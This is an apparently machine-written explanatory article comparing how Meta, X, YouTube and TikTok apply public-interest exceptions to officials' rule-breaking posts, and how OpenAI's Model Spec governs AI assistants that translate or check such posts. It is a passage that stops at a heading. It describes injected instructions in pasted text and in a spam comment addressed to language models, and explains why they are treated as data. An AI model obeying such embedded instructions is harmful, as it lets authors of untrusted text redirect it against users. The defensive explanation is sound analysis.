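# Public-figure and newsworthiness exceptions in AI moderation and assistant refusals

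## What the exceptions are and how moderation and refusal decisions are made

Public-figure and newsworthiness exceptions allow an online platform to keep up posts that break its content rules when the public has reason to see them. They typically apply to politicians' words and to images of war or protest. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced its version, the newsworthiness allowance, in October 2016 after worldwide criticism of its removal of the "Napalm Girl" photograph, according to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude don't host posts, but a related problem arises when a user wants help with words from an official (anyone who holds elected or appointed public office) that the assistant normally avoids producing.

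In an invented case, a country's interior minister posts four days before an election: "Polling stations in the eastern districts have moved to the county hall. The parasites who live there can walk." The stations have not moved, so the post could keep people from voting. It also insults an ethnic minority, to which most people in the eastern districts belong. The minister's own ministry organises the election.

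The platform runs the post through a classifier, a program that scores how likely content is to break a given rule. A human reviewer may then have to apply the rules to the minister's words. A newspaper posts a screenshot under the headline "Minister gives false polling place", so the classifier also receives the same words from an account that is trying to correct them. Meanwhile, four people paste the post into an AI assistant. One asks for a summary, one asks for a translation into the minority's language, one asks whether the claim is true, and one asks for a more persuasive version. Summarising, translating and rewriting are all transformation requests, meaning requests to work on text that the user supplies, but a translation helps readers learn what the minister said, while a more persuasive version helps the falsehood spread.

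### How a platform handles the post

Drawing on their experience at Facebook, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) explained in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* that platforms find possible violations through user reports and through classifiers that inspect content as it arrives. The classifier only predicts whether a post breaks the rules. A separate system, Meta (2022) wrote, determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human review. It compares the classifier's score with a threshold above which the platform acts. For example, a platform might delete posts automatically at 0.95 and send anything above 0.60 to reviewers. The minister's post might score 0.88 for hate speech, because "parasites" is a common slur but the sentence names no group, so it would go to a reviewer. A company that wanted to favour ministers could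 raise the deletion threshold for their accounts without changing the classifier.

Halevy and colleagues argued that the software should err on the side of catching too much and leave the final decision to reviewers. In their account, factual claims, unlike insults, go to outside fact-checkers, whose rating the platform can apply to identical copies. Meta ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. Where a platform uses outside fact-checkers, a fact-checking exemption (a rule that keeps officials' own statements from being rated) would prevent them from rating the minister's claim about polling stations but would not change how the insult is handled.

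Meta ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, not by order of arrival. This should put a minister's post near the top in election week. The reviewer still needs local knowledge, because someone who does not know who lives in the eastern districts will read "parasites" as plain rudeness. Meta's *How review teams work* describes sending such posts to teams with the right language and subject expertise, who can pass them on to specialists, a step called escalation.

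By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for at least 90% automation in some categories by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta puts the models' error rate 13% below that of human reviewers, and promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some of the remaining human teams have shrunk by a third or a half, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be right, because the models could make fewer errors on average and still misjudge the rare post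 whose meaning depends on who wrote it and where.

A post can get special treatment at several points between the first flag and its removal. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from the December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* by the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The most direct form is what Meta calls a technical correction, which automatically blocks enforcement of one rule against one account. Meta applied about a thousand of these a day, mainly for spam and impersonation, so the minister's insult would probably not qualify.

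Cross-check matters more. It gives extra review to posts that Meta has flagged but not yet acted on, and guarantees that review to accounts on a list. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the list had about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, including politicians and government officials. After the initial flag, a listed minister's post goes to a regional team that knows the language. If that team finds a violation, the post moves to a more senior team, the first that can remove it or grant a newsworthiness allowance. Policy, communications and legal staff may review it next, and then the company's leadership. There can be up to five reviews, and a finding of "no violation" at any stage ends the process, so removal requires several reviewers in a row to find a violation and one lenient reviewer can prevent it.

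The post stays visible during the review. The Oversight Board reported that decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about twelve for users in the United States. At that pace, the minister's post with the false polling place would still be online when voting began. The figures date from 2021 and 2022, and Meta has since committed to time limits for these reviews.

A newspaper that is not on any of Meta's lists depends on an algorithm to pick out posts that were likely flagged by mistake. If no one reviews the post within two to four days, the original decision takes effect. If the post is removed, the newspaper can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which hears only a small selection of cases.

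### Exceptions, error prevention and context rules

The minister's post and the newspaper's post might both survive, for unrelated reasons.

If Meta grants the minister a newsworthiness allowance, it makes an exception in the strict sense. It accepts that the post breaks a rule but keeps it up because it has judged that the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The argument for an allowance here is that voters should know that the minister in charge of the election insults some of them and sends them to the wrong building, and the argument against it is that some of those voters will follow the minister's directions.

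Error prevention protects posts that break no rule. At the time of the Board's inquiry, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Reviewers who rechecked posts the algorithm had selected in early 2022 found that 70 to 80% broke no rule. According to a separate Oversight Board decision, Meta also runs a system that looks for mistakes after it has acted. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. The Oversight Board (2026) called this an enforcement error that the company's mistake-prevention systems should have caught, and asked why cross-check did not cover the coalition. No Kings needed a review before the suspension rather than a newsworthiness allowance.

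A context rule limits what counts as a violation. If the ban on hateful insults exempts people who report, condemn or satirise them, the newspaper's screenshot of the minister's message does not break it. Any front-line reviewer can apply such a rule if the purpose of the post is visible, but often it is not. In a case about a newspaper's post, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing content about dangerous organisations by default unless users had made clear that they meant to "report". Meta also uses software that acts on new posts that closely match known violations. The company's 2022 explanation gives the example of a misleading image, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical copy in which two changed words make the headline accurate, a difference that people easily see but software has difficulty detecting. A newspaper that posts a screenshot of the minister's message with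 a short correction underneath produces the same kind of near-copy.

The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision (2022) shows most clearly how much depends on the choice of mechanism. The day after the military coup of October 2021, a Facebook user posted a video of a badly wounded civilian, with a caption urging people not to trust the army. Meta's software flagged it and a human reviewer removed it. The removal was correct under the rule as written, which banned all such footage even though the policy's introduction said there was room for raising awareness. Meta granted a newsworthiness allowance three days after the post went up, but because of an internal miscommunication it took nearly five more weeks to restore the video, behind a warning screen. Meta had documented 17 allowances under this policy in a year, against 90.7 million removals in the first three quarters of 2021.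 The Board agreed with the result but asked Meta to write a standing context rule for footage that documents abuses. A standing rule seems right for any recurring kind of post. Allowances granted 17 times a year may suit a single startling post by a minister, but they cannot be the main protection for evidence of war crimes.

In practice the mechanisms overlap. Meta says cross-check reviewers apply the same standards as everyone else. The Board called such statements misleading because only a small share of all content reaches a reviewer authorized to apply the full set of rules. About 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for enforcement reached such a reviewer through cross-check. The program is designed to prevent errors, but it also gives listed officials a much better chance of an exception. Counting only the formal allowances therefore underestimates how differently Meta treats officials.

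### Speaker, subject and target

In the original post, the minister is the speaker. In the newspaper's post, the minister is the subject, and if angry readers reply with threats, the minister becomes the target. Public standing has a different effect in each role. It may give a speaker more leeway, but it usually reduces a target's protection, on the view that people who seek office must put up with harsher criticism.

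The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, decided in September 2026, concerned an apparently AI-generated Facebook video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. The councillor, who had never said this, reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. The Board assessed the video under three policies. A majority held that it was hate speech against refugees and had to be removed. As misinformation alone, it would have needed only a prominent AI label, and the bullying rules did not require removal because elected officials get less protection than private people. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed views and was political speech that deserved a higher bar for removal. A classifier that became more lenient whenever a politician appeared to be speaking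 would have protected this kind of forgery.

The ruling also distinguishes falsehood from harm, and the same distinction applies to the minister's post. The claim about polling stations is false and can lead to lost votes. The insult is harmful but contains no claim a fact-checker could rate. Officials also make false statements that hurt nobody, such as inflated attendance figures for a rally, and true ones that endanger people, such as a critic's home address. A rule written for one of these cases will often give the wrong result in another.

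### What shapes an assistant's answer

A refusal is an assistant's failure to do what the user asked, whether it declines openly or dodges the task. Refusals can come from several layers of the system.

The deepest layer is training, in which developers adjust a language model by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Anthropic trains Claude this way to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Some developers also publish a model specification, a document on how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's specification as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Because training produces tendencies rather than a list of ministers to look up, any leniency or caution towards officials has to come from patterns the model has learned, unless another layer adds it.

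The assistant's decisions also depend on its instructions. A company that builds a product on the model, such as the newspaper with a reader-help tool, writes system instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These can conflict with what the user wants, and OpenAI uses a ranking called the Chain of Command to settle which instruction applies. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the February 2025 ranking as the platform's rules first, then the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, general guidelines and, last, untrusted text. The minister's post counts as untrusted text when somebody pastes it in, so if it contained the words "tell everyone to vote at the county hall", the assistant should translate them and not obey them.

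Many services also run separate filters on what the user sends and on what the model is about to return. These work much like a platform's classifier, scoring the text and blocking it if the score passes a threshold. An output filter that checks only the finished translation may block it for containing a slur, even if the translation is accurate and the reader needs it. The user gets a refusal whether the model or a filter caused it, and an outside tester can seldom tell which one did.

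To tell a user whether the claim is true, the assistant also needs current information, because older training text can't show where a polling station is this week. Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterms, covering topics such as candidates, dates and voting procedures, and found that two of its models used web search 92% and 95% of the time. Those prompts were neutral questions. Pasting in a minister's confident announcement is a harder test because it gives the model a wrong answer along with the question. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a data feed, compiled with state and local election officials, that supplies US voting locations to ChatGPT. In a country without such a feed, the minister's own ministry may be the most official source a search finds.

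### The question and the evidence

Should classifiers and assistants treat an official's false or harmful statement differently from the same statement by anyone else? A platform could give a minister a higher threshold, extra review or an allowance. It could also apply a stricter standard, since people are more likely to believe a minister about where to vote. For an assistant, the question is whether the speaker's public office should affect what the assistant will translate, check or rewrite.

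Different parts of this question require different kinds of evidence. Company rules and laws show what firms have promised or must do. Whether public office can justify unequal treatment at all is a philosophical question. The harm from wrong decisions in either direction depends on how accurate the classifiers are and who bears the mistakes. Individual cases show how a mechanism fails but not how often. Platform data can supply frequencies, though the companies choose what to count and publish. For assistants, researchers can run controlled tests by sending the same request many times and changing only the politician's name.

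## What platform rules say about posts by officials

A platform can base a public-interest exception on who posts or on what the post says. X limits its exception to officials, candidates and political parties. Meta, YouTube and TikTok apply theirs to anyone, depending on the content, although TikTok also has gentler penalties for politicians' accounts that repeatedly break its rules. This choice affects the newspaper that reported the interior minister's false polling place more than it affects the minister, because an exception limited to political speakers doesn't cover the newspaper.

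### Meta's presumption and its withdrawal

Meta's newsworthiness allowance gave politicians no special treatment when it began in 2016. In September 2019, Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Facebook (the company's name until 2021), announced that the company would not take down politicians' posts that broke its rules, according to a news story carried by techyes.pages.dev. Facebook would presume that anything a politician said was newsworthy and leave it up unless there was a good reason to remove it. Clegg excluded paid advertisements, and Facebook could still remove posts dangerous enough to outweigh the public interest.

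The company dropped the presumption in June 2021, in its response to the Oversight Board's ruling on Donald Trump's suspension. Under the current policy, anyone's posts, including those of politicians and news outlets, are eligible for a newsworthiness allowance, and Meta does "not presume that any person's speech is inherently newsworthy". The speaker's identity may still count in the balancing, though Meta does not explain how much.

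Before Meta's reviewers pass a post to its Content Policy team, they consider whether it reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety and whether it voices a view under debate in a political process. They also consider the country's circumstances, such as an election or a war, whether the speech concerns governance or politics, and the country's political structure, including whether the press is free. Meta does not explain whether these last three factors count for or against leaving a post up. During an election, a minister's words are more useful to voters, but a false claim about where to vote is also more dangerous. In a country without a free press, a post may be the only way for people to learn what an official said, but the official's critics also have less chance to correct it.

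Meta also says it removes even newsworthy content when leaving it up presents a risk of physical, emotional or financial harm. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most allowances, because posts that break rules on hate or violence nearly always carry some such risk. The company's published examples suggest that it weighs the risk against the public interest. It kept up a video of soldiers beating and mocking Armenian prisoners of war, although showing prisoners' faces can endanger them. Meta had no evidence that such videos led to further mistreatment, and it thought the footage could help people hold the perpetrators to account.

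Two of Meta's examples come from officials. Ukraine's defence ministry posted a video that briefly showed a charred body, and a Brazilian federal deputy included a film clip with nudity in a post criticising the government's neglect of cinema. Both used a rule-breaking image to document or illustrate something. Meta gives no example of an official who lied or insulted a minority, so the list is a poor guide to how it would treat the interior minister.

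An allowance can be "narrow", covering a single piece of content, or "scaled", covering content such as a phrase wherever it appears. If Meta gave the minister's post a narrow allowance, a supporter who copied out the insult would still be breaking the rules. A scaled allowance for the phrase would protect the supporter too. Meta puts a warning screen over sensitive or disturbing material and can limit it to adults, but the policy does not require any mark on an allowed text-only post. The company documents a few dozen allowances a year.

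### The fact-checking exemption and the changes of January 2025

Facebook's fact-checking exemption for politicians' own statements began before the 2019 presumption and continued after it ended. It covered candidates, office-holders, many cabinet appointees, parties and party leaders. When fact-checkers rate a post "false", Facebook labels it and shows it to fewer people but does not remove it. The exemption spared politicians both the label and the reduced distribution. It did not apply when a politician shared links, photos or videos that fact-checkers had already debunked.

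In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and move to Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. A note appears once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Politicians' exemption from fact-checking therefore lost its purpose in the United States. American politicians may have become easier to correct, because Meta lets contributors write notes on their posts, but the correction is weaker because a note does not reduce how many people see the post. Outside the United States, the exemption still covers politicians' own statements wherever Meta works with fact-checkers.

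Other parts of the announcement probably affect officials more. Meta narrowed its rule on hate speech. It also set its automated systems to focus on the gravest violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, to act on less serious ones only after a user reports them, and to require more confidence before removing anything. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, predicted to the *New York Times* that much of what Meta used to remove, about 277 million items a year, could now stay up (*YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos*, 2025, as published in The Star). That figure covers all removals, so it doesn't measure the size of the change. An official needs an exception only when the platform has found a violation, so a platform that looks for fewer violations will grant fewer exceptions without becoming any stricter.

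### X's notice

Twitter (renamed X in 2023) said in 2019 that world leaders' accounts were not entirely above its policies. It would enforce its rules in some areas against any account, without considering the public interest. In other cases involving world leaders, it would "err on the side of leaving the content up" if there was a clear public interest in doing so.

X now has three criteria, and a post must meet all of them:

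1. The post breaks at least one of X's rules.
2. It comes from a high-profile account.
3. The account represents a current or potential member of a governmental or legislative body, at any level from local to supranational. This covers people in elected or appointed leadership positions, candidates and nominees for office, and registered political parties.

The interior minister qualifies. A newspaper does not, and neither does a former president who is not running for anything.

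The enforcement team then passes every eligible post to the Trust & Safety team, which writes a recommendation after considering the local context and the potential for offline harm. Senior leaders from Trust & Safety make the final decision, either removing the post or placing it behind a notice, a screen that explains the violation and lets readers click through. X sets no deadline for any of these steps.

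When X puts a notice on an official's post, it limits likes, reposts and sharing, and stops recommending the post. X aims to let people read and discuss what the official said without helping it spread. Meta's allowance, by contrast, can leave a rule-breaking post in circulation with no sign that it broke a rule.

X weighs the public interest against the likelihood and severity of harm when choosing between the notice and removal. It leans towards the notice if a post addresses other officials or institutions as part of a public debate, makes a larger point about someone's public role, adds context to geopolitical events, or has value as a public record. It leans towards removal if the post calls for action that could harm a particular person or group, or could directly interfere with someone's fundamental rights.

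Whether X is likely to keep an official's post depends heavily on which rule the post broke. X does not expect ever to make an exception for promoting terrorism. It is unlikely to make one for threats of violence, though it might keep a post that is only remotely connected to actual violence or is the only source of the information. X will probably remove a post that gives a private person's address, but it may keep up, behind a notice, a post that only threatens to publish the address, because the address itself is absent. For election interference, which includes misleading people about where to vote, X acknowledges that the public may have a strong interest in knowing what the official posted, but considers it "very unlikely" that the post would stay up.

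Hateful conduct, harassment and graphic media are more likely to get a notice. X's reason is that people should have direct access to powerful figures and a full public record of what they do. This division seems sensible, because readers who click through a notice to an insult learn something about the official, but a notice may not stop them from going to the wrong building if a post gives a false polling place. But X's list has no general category for false statements. If a minister invents crime figures without breaking any of X's rules, the exception doesn't apply and the post stays up without a notice.

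### YouTube's exceptions and the half-video rule

YouTube has described its approach to politicians in ways that seem to conflict. In 2019 its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, spoke of leaving up politicians' rule-breaking content "because we think it's important for other people to see", as quoted by techyes.pages.dev. In 2020 the company wrote in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* that it enforced its policies consistently, regardless of the speaker's position. Both statements can be true if exceptions depend on a video's context or news value rather than the speaker's position, and YouTube's written rules work roughly this way.

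YouTube calls these exceptions EDSA, short for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic. A reviewer first checks whether a video breaks a rule, then looks at what context the video gives and where that context appears. A clip of somebody making a false claim about who may vote has a better chance of staying up if the video also makes clear that the claim is false. YouTube also makes some exceptions solely because the content is in the public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches, debates over government actions, and comments at a public hearing that dispute health guidance.

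YouTube's list of settings has grown. An earlier page, *supporting elections*, gave the example of national political candidates on the campaign trail. Naidu (2025) of Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in platforms' terms, reported in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that the company added parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions to several of its policies in December 2025.

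By then YouTube's moderators had been working under looser instructions for a year. According to training material that the *New York Times* reviewed, from 18 December 2024 a video in the public interest could stay online even if up to half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter before. The definition of public interest covered discussions of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and censorship, among other topics. Moderators were to avoid restricting a video when the value of free expression "may outweigh harm risk", and to take doubtful videos to their superiors instead of removing them. A spokesperson told the newspaper that YouTube updates its guidance because the definition of public interest "is always evolving". YouTube's public explanation of the exceptions contains no figure for the share of a video that may break the rules.

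The Star describes three videos that YouTube used in the training:

- One claimed, falsely, that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube judged it newsworthy because it covered recent actions by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and mentions of other political figures added to its newsworthiness. YouTube rated the risk of harm as low because the video's creator did not explicitly advise against vaccination. The video later disappeared from the site for unknown reasons.
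- A 43-minute discussion of cabinet hearings contained a slur about a transgender person. YouTube counted this as a single violation.
- In a South Korean video of more than three hours, a commentator imagined former president Yoon Suk Yeol in a guillotine. YouTube considered the wish "not feasible".

All three videos were about officials, and commentators did most or all of the talking. If naming a politician makes a video more newsworthy, the exception can protect almost anyone who talks about politics, including people who repeat an official's falsehood and add falsehoods of their own.

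The half-video rule also measures the wrong thing in cases like the minister's. If the minister posts only a 12-second clip of the two sentences about the polling stations, the whole video breaks the rules. In a recording of a 40-minute rally, the same 12 seconds make up 0.5% of the video, far below even the old limit. The false directions are equally misleading in both versions. Moderators must still consider the risk of harm, so the rally video would not automatically be safe, but a length limit does not help them judge a short, dangerous statement.

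### TikTok's split between posts and accounts

The guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) took effect in September 2025. A change log titled *Community Guidelines* (2026) records that TikTok then announced a new version would replace them on 24 September 2026. Another tracker, ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines* (2026), lists a change on 25 September.

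TikTok's 2025 guidelines held officials' posts to the same rules as everyone else's. The previous version, *Accounts and Features* (2024), said more bluntly that TikTok would treat politicians' content "just like any other account and remove violations". The penalties for accounts did differ. TikTok could ban ordinary users for repeated violations, but if a politician, cabinet minister or news organisation repeatedly committed less serious violations, it could instead temporarily remove the account from followers' feeds and the For You feed, where TikTok recommends videos. In limited cases, it also temporarily stopped the account from posting. It could still ban these accounts immediately for a single serious violation.

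TikTok was stricter with politicians in other respects. It barred their accounts from earning money through its creator programmes and from raising campaign funds, and it did not accept paid political advertising.

TikTok's public-interest exceptions covered documentary, educational, medical or scientific, satirical and artistic material, as well as counterspeech, meaning posts that answer harmful speech. The list did not include holding public office. TikTok could also keep a qualifying video out of the For You feed, or add a warning screen or a context label. This would have an effect close to that of X's notice, but TikTok's exceptions were open to anyone whose video served one of the listed purposes.

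### Officials as targets

X is more likely to keep a post up behind a notice if it attacks other officials in a public debate, and more likely to remove it if it attacks a private person without relevant political context. Even a hyperbolic political remark that breaks the rule on suicide or self-harm may stay up if it targets a public figure. Only officials, candidates and parties qualify for the exception, so a minister's insult to another minister may stay up behind a notice, but the exception doesn't protect a citizen who uses the same words. Meta's bullying rules apply to all speakers, and they gave the Scottish councillor in the fake video less protection than a private person.

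TikTok's 2025 rule on AI-generated video banned using private people's likenesses without their consent. It had no such general ban for public figures, including officials, business leaders and celebrities, but it barred realistic fakes that degraded them, linked them to crime or showed them taking political positions they had never taken.

Platform rules occasionally give officials extra protection. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* prohibit false claims that a candidate or sitting official is ineligible because of age, citizenship or death. This prohibition is meant to protect elections, but it also benefits the politicians.

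### The minister's post under each rule

All four platforms prohibit false information about where to vote, so the minister's post breaks a rule on each of them. Meta's rule is separate from its fact-checking programme, so the fact-checking exemption does not apply to it. The table shows the most probable results, and its middle column covers the insult alone. The YouTube results apply if the minister speaks the words on video.

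| Platform | The minister's whole post | The insult alone | The newspaper's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Removal, unless senior staff grant an allowance | Removal or an allowance, depending on the balancing test | Stays if reviewers see that it reports or condemns |
| X | Removal | Notice or removal | Cannot get a notice and depends on how staff read the rules |
| YouTube | Removal as a short clip, but may stay as part of a campaign speech | The same | Stays if the context is in the right place |
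| TikTok (2025 rules) | Removal | Removal | May stay as documentary or counterspeech, perhaps with limited reach |

X and YouTube differ most over the whole post. X names misleading voting information as a harm that an official's position will hardly ever excuse. YouTube also prohibits such information, but lists campaign speeches among the possible exceptions to that policy, warning that this "is not a pass to promote misinformation". YouTube defines voter suppression as content "aiming to mislead" voters, so the minister could claim to have made an honest mistake. That defence may fail, because one of YouTube's examples of forbidden content is simply telling viewers an incorrect voting date. The minister could make the same claim under X's rule, which prohibits using the service "for the purpose of manipulating or interfering in elections", although X's examples of violations include posts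 that may mislead people about where to vote.

On YouTube, the newspaper also has to consider where it puts the context. The elections policy accepts context in a video's title or description, but the hate speech policy requires it in the video or audio, where viewers will get it even if another website embeds the clip. If the newspaper plays the minister's words and puts its correction only in the description, it meets the context requirement for the statement about the polling place but not for the insult. The newspaper could fix this by adding a few seconds of narration.

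Reviewers on every platform also need to know where people should vote. TikTok sent suspected misinformation to specialists who could search a database of earlier fact-checks or ask its fact-checking partners. A new claim about the eastern districts would not be in the database, and fact-checkers, like an assistant searching the web, might find no source more official than the minister's own ministry. TikTok also exempted official electoral bodies from its ban on political advertising so they could run informational advertisements about voting, an exception that relies on those bodies telling the truth.

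### What staff decide and what software could decide

The companies leave the balancing to people. Meta's Content Policy team does it, and senior leaders at X make the final decision. YouTube's moderators escalate videos they are unsure about. TikTok used automatic removal mainly for clear-cut violations such as nudity, and sent potential violations to moderators when its software's classification was less certain.

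Software could take over much of the work around that judgement. It can check whether an account belongs to a minister or candidate, if somebody keeps the list up to date. It can estimate what share of a video breaks a rule, or find every copy of a phrase that has a scaled allowance. Once X's leaders have chosen the notice, software can apply it and stop recommending the post. TikTok was already using language models to pull factual claims out of videos so that moderators could assess them faster. The platform would still have to judge whether a country's voters gain more from seeing a minister's insult than the minority loses.

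X promises that its staff will escalate every eligible post, but if a classifier deletes the minister's post first, the leaders who might have chosen a notice have nothing to review. X could prevent this by checking the account before any automatic deletion. Such a check is easy to build because X's exception depends on who is speaking. Meta's allowance and TikTok's exceptions are harder to protect this way because they are open to everyone, and no list of accounts can identify in advance the bystander whose video will turn out to be newsworthy.

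## What AI companies' rules say about political speech and public figures

X checks who posted something that breaks its rules before deciding whether to keep it up. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT on political persuasion, hateful language and pasted text are the same whether a minister or a private citizen wrote the words. The outcome depends instead on who supplied the text, what the user wants done with it and who will read the result.

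Public office does count in two narrower ways. ChatGPT may give out some contact details for officials that it would withhold for private people, and OpenAI treats election officials as the authority on voting procedures. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta write their own rules for their models, so a request that ChatGPT should accept may get a different answer from Claude, Gemini, Grok or Meta AI.

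OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should respond, and its usage policies bind the people and companies that use the models. OpenAI enforces the usage policies by looking for abuse and restricting or closing accounts. ChatGPT may help with a task that the usage policies forbid, because it is often unclear from the conversation what a user will do with the result.

### How the Model Spec has changed

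OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such a document lets outsiders judge whether a company intended a model's response. For example, if ChatGPT refuses to translate the minister's post, a reader can check whether the refusal follows OpenAI's policy or is a mistake.

The 2024 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec left some rules out of the ranking that settles conflicts between instructions. The February 2025 edition added them all to the ranking, according to thezvi's list of changes. OpenAI also replaced a ban on promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity with an instruction not to actively break the law. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the new edition as a commitment to intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm.

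OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes. In September 2025 the company renamed the top level of authority "Root" and put it above the level for its own system messages, to make clear which rules no conversation can override. It also adopted a style of refusal called safe completion, in which the model explains what it can't do and helps with whatever it can. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification matters when a voter doesn't question the minister's announcement and just asks for the quickest bus to the county hall.

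The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This could help ChatGPT tell a journalist from a campaign worker when both paste in the same post.

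Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 edition should therefore still be a good guide to OpenAI's approach, although the company has since adjusted some defaults. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

### Which instructions take priority

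In that edition, OpenAI (2025) gave each rule one of five levels of authority. The level determined who could change the rule in a particular conversation.

| Level | Who could override a rule | Rules that affect political requests |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Targeted political manipulation, hateful content, privacy, work on pasted text |
| System | OpenAI | Compliance with local law, limits on gore |
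| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction | Caution in legal, medical and financial advice |
| User | Developers or users, by explicit instruction | Objectivity, honesty, no gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | Developers or users, even by implication | No topic is off limits |

Because objectivity was only a user-level default, a user could ask for a one-sided defence of the minister's record. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The correct response makes the case, starting with industrialisation, and mentions that the regime killed millions. But no user could get the model to write a new ethnic insult, because the rule on hateful content was at Root. If two Root rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing.

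A minister had no special authority in this ranking. Authority came from a person's role in the conversation, as developer or user, and quoted text had none. In another example, the model has to decide whether a comment advertising a cryptocurrency is spam. The comment includes a message to language models saying it is "definitely not spam", but the correct answer is still that it is spam. By the same logic, the minister couldn't protect a post by adding that it was an official notice and exempt from moderation.

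However, a platform that used the model as a classifier would be the developer, and OpenAI generally gave developers wide latitude. The platform could instruct the model to apply a higher threshold to ministers' posts. Under the Spec's fairness rule, the model was supposed to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. For example, a mathematical proof should get the same mark whether Mike or Maria wrote it. The rule doesn't settle whether a minister's office is an irrelevant detail or a good reason for different treatment, so the platform has to decide.

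### Summarising and translating the post

OpenAI's Root rule on transformation requests allowed the model to translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify text the user supplied, or correct its grammar, even if the model would not normally produce such text. The exception applied to "restricted" content, such as private data or dangerous instructions, and to "sensitive" content, such as gore or hateful language. It did not apply to sexual content involving minors, which the model was not allowed to produce in any form.

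So if a user pasted in the minister's post, ChatGPT should have summarised or translated it, including the insult. The post's political subject was no reason to refuse either. OpenAI held that refusing to discuss a polarising event was itself an agenda, because silence favours the established account. Developers could still restrict topics, so a recipe app's assistant could decline to discuss the election.

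The outcome could change if the user didn't supply the words. One of OpenAI's examples contains the same insult that the minister used. A user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The correct response quotes a line, labels it as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. A response that quotes the line uncritically, as a common slogan of the time, breaks the rule. The model could therefore translate an insult the user had pasted in without adding comment, but it had to put any insult it supplied itself in a critical or analytical context.

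This distinction makes a pasted link less useful than pasted text, because the exception did not let the model fetch disallowed content from an address or title the user provided. If someone sent only a link to the minister's post, ChatGPT could still report its contents, but it would have to treat the insult as something to describe and explain.

OpenAI justified the exception by arguing that a user who already has the text gains little ability to do harm when the model transforms it, especially since other tools can translate and check spelling. The company also wanted to support content moderation, where people need software to sort hateful material. The argument is strong for a moderator or a reporter who needs to know what the minister wrote, but weaker for a translation into the minority's language, which can spread the false polling place to people who could not have read the original.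 Those people may be the ones the minister wants to mislead, but they also have the most reason to know what the minister calls them.

A translator's note would solve much of this problem, and there was some support for one in OpenAI's honesty rule, which barred the model from misleading users or third parties, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that knew the stations hadn't moved should probably have added a sentence after the translation. But honesty was a user-level rule, so an instruction to return only the translation may have been enough to remove the note. The Spec also had a rule on preventing imminent real-world harm, but its examples were physical dangers such as a gas leak and unstable scaffolding, so losing a vote probably would not count.

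Intent mattered only if the user revealed it. The model was to refuse when a user indicated an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same help in another context, but it was not to ask about a user's purpose to decide whether to help. If misleading voters is a crime in the minister's country, the model should have refused a campaign worker who said the translation was meant to keep the eastern districts from voting, but it would have translated for one who kept quiet. OpenAI left cases of undisclosed intent to monitoring and other measures outside the Spec, reasoning that the model often lacks the context to judge.

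The exception could also apply to private information. If the minister posted a critic's home address, the model could apparently repeat it in a translation of the pasted post, although it was not allowed to look the address up for anyone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and receives a table of names and phone numbers.

### Checking whether the claim is true

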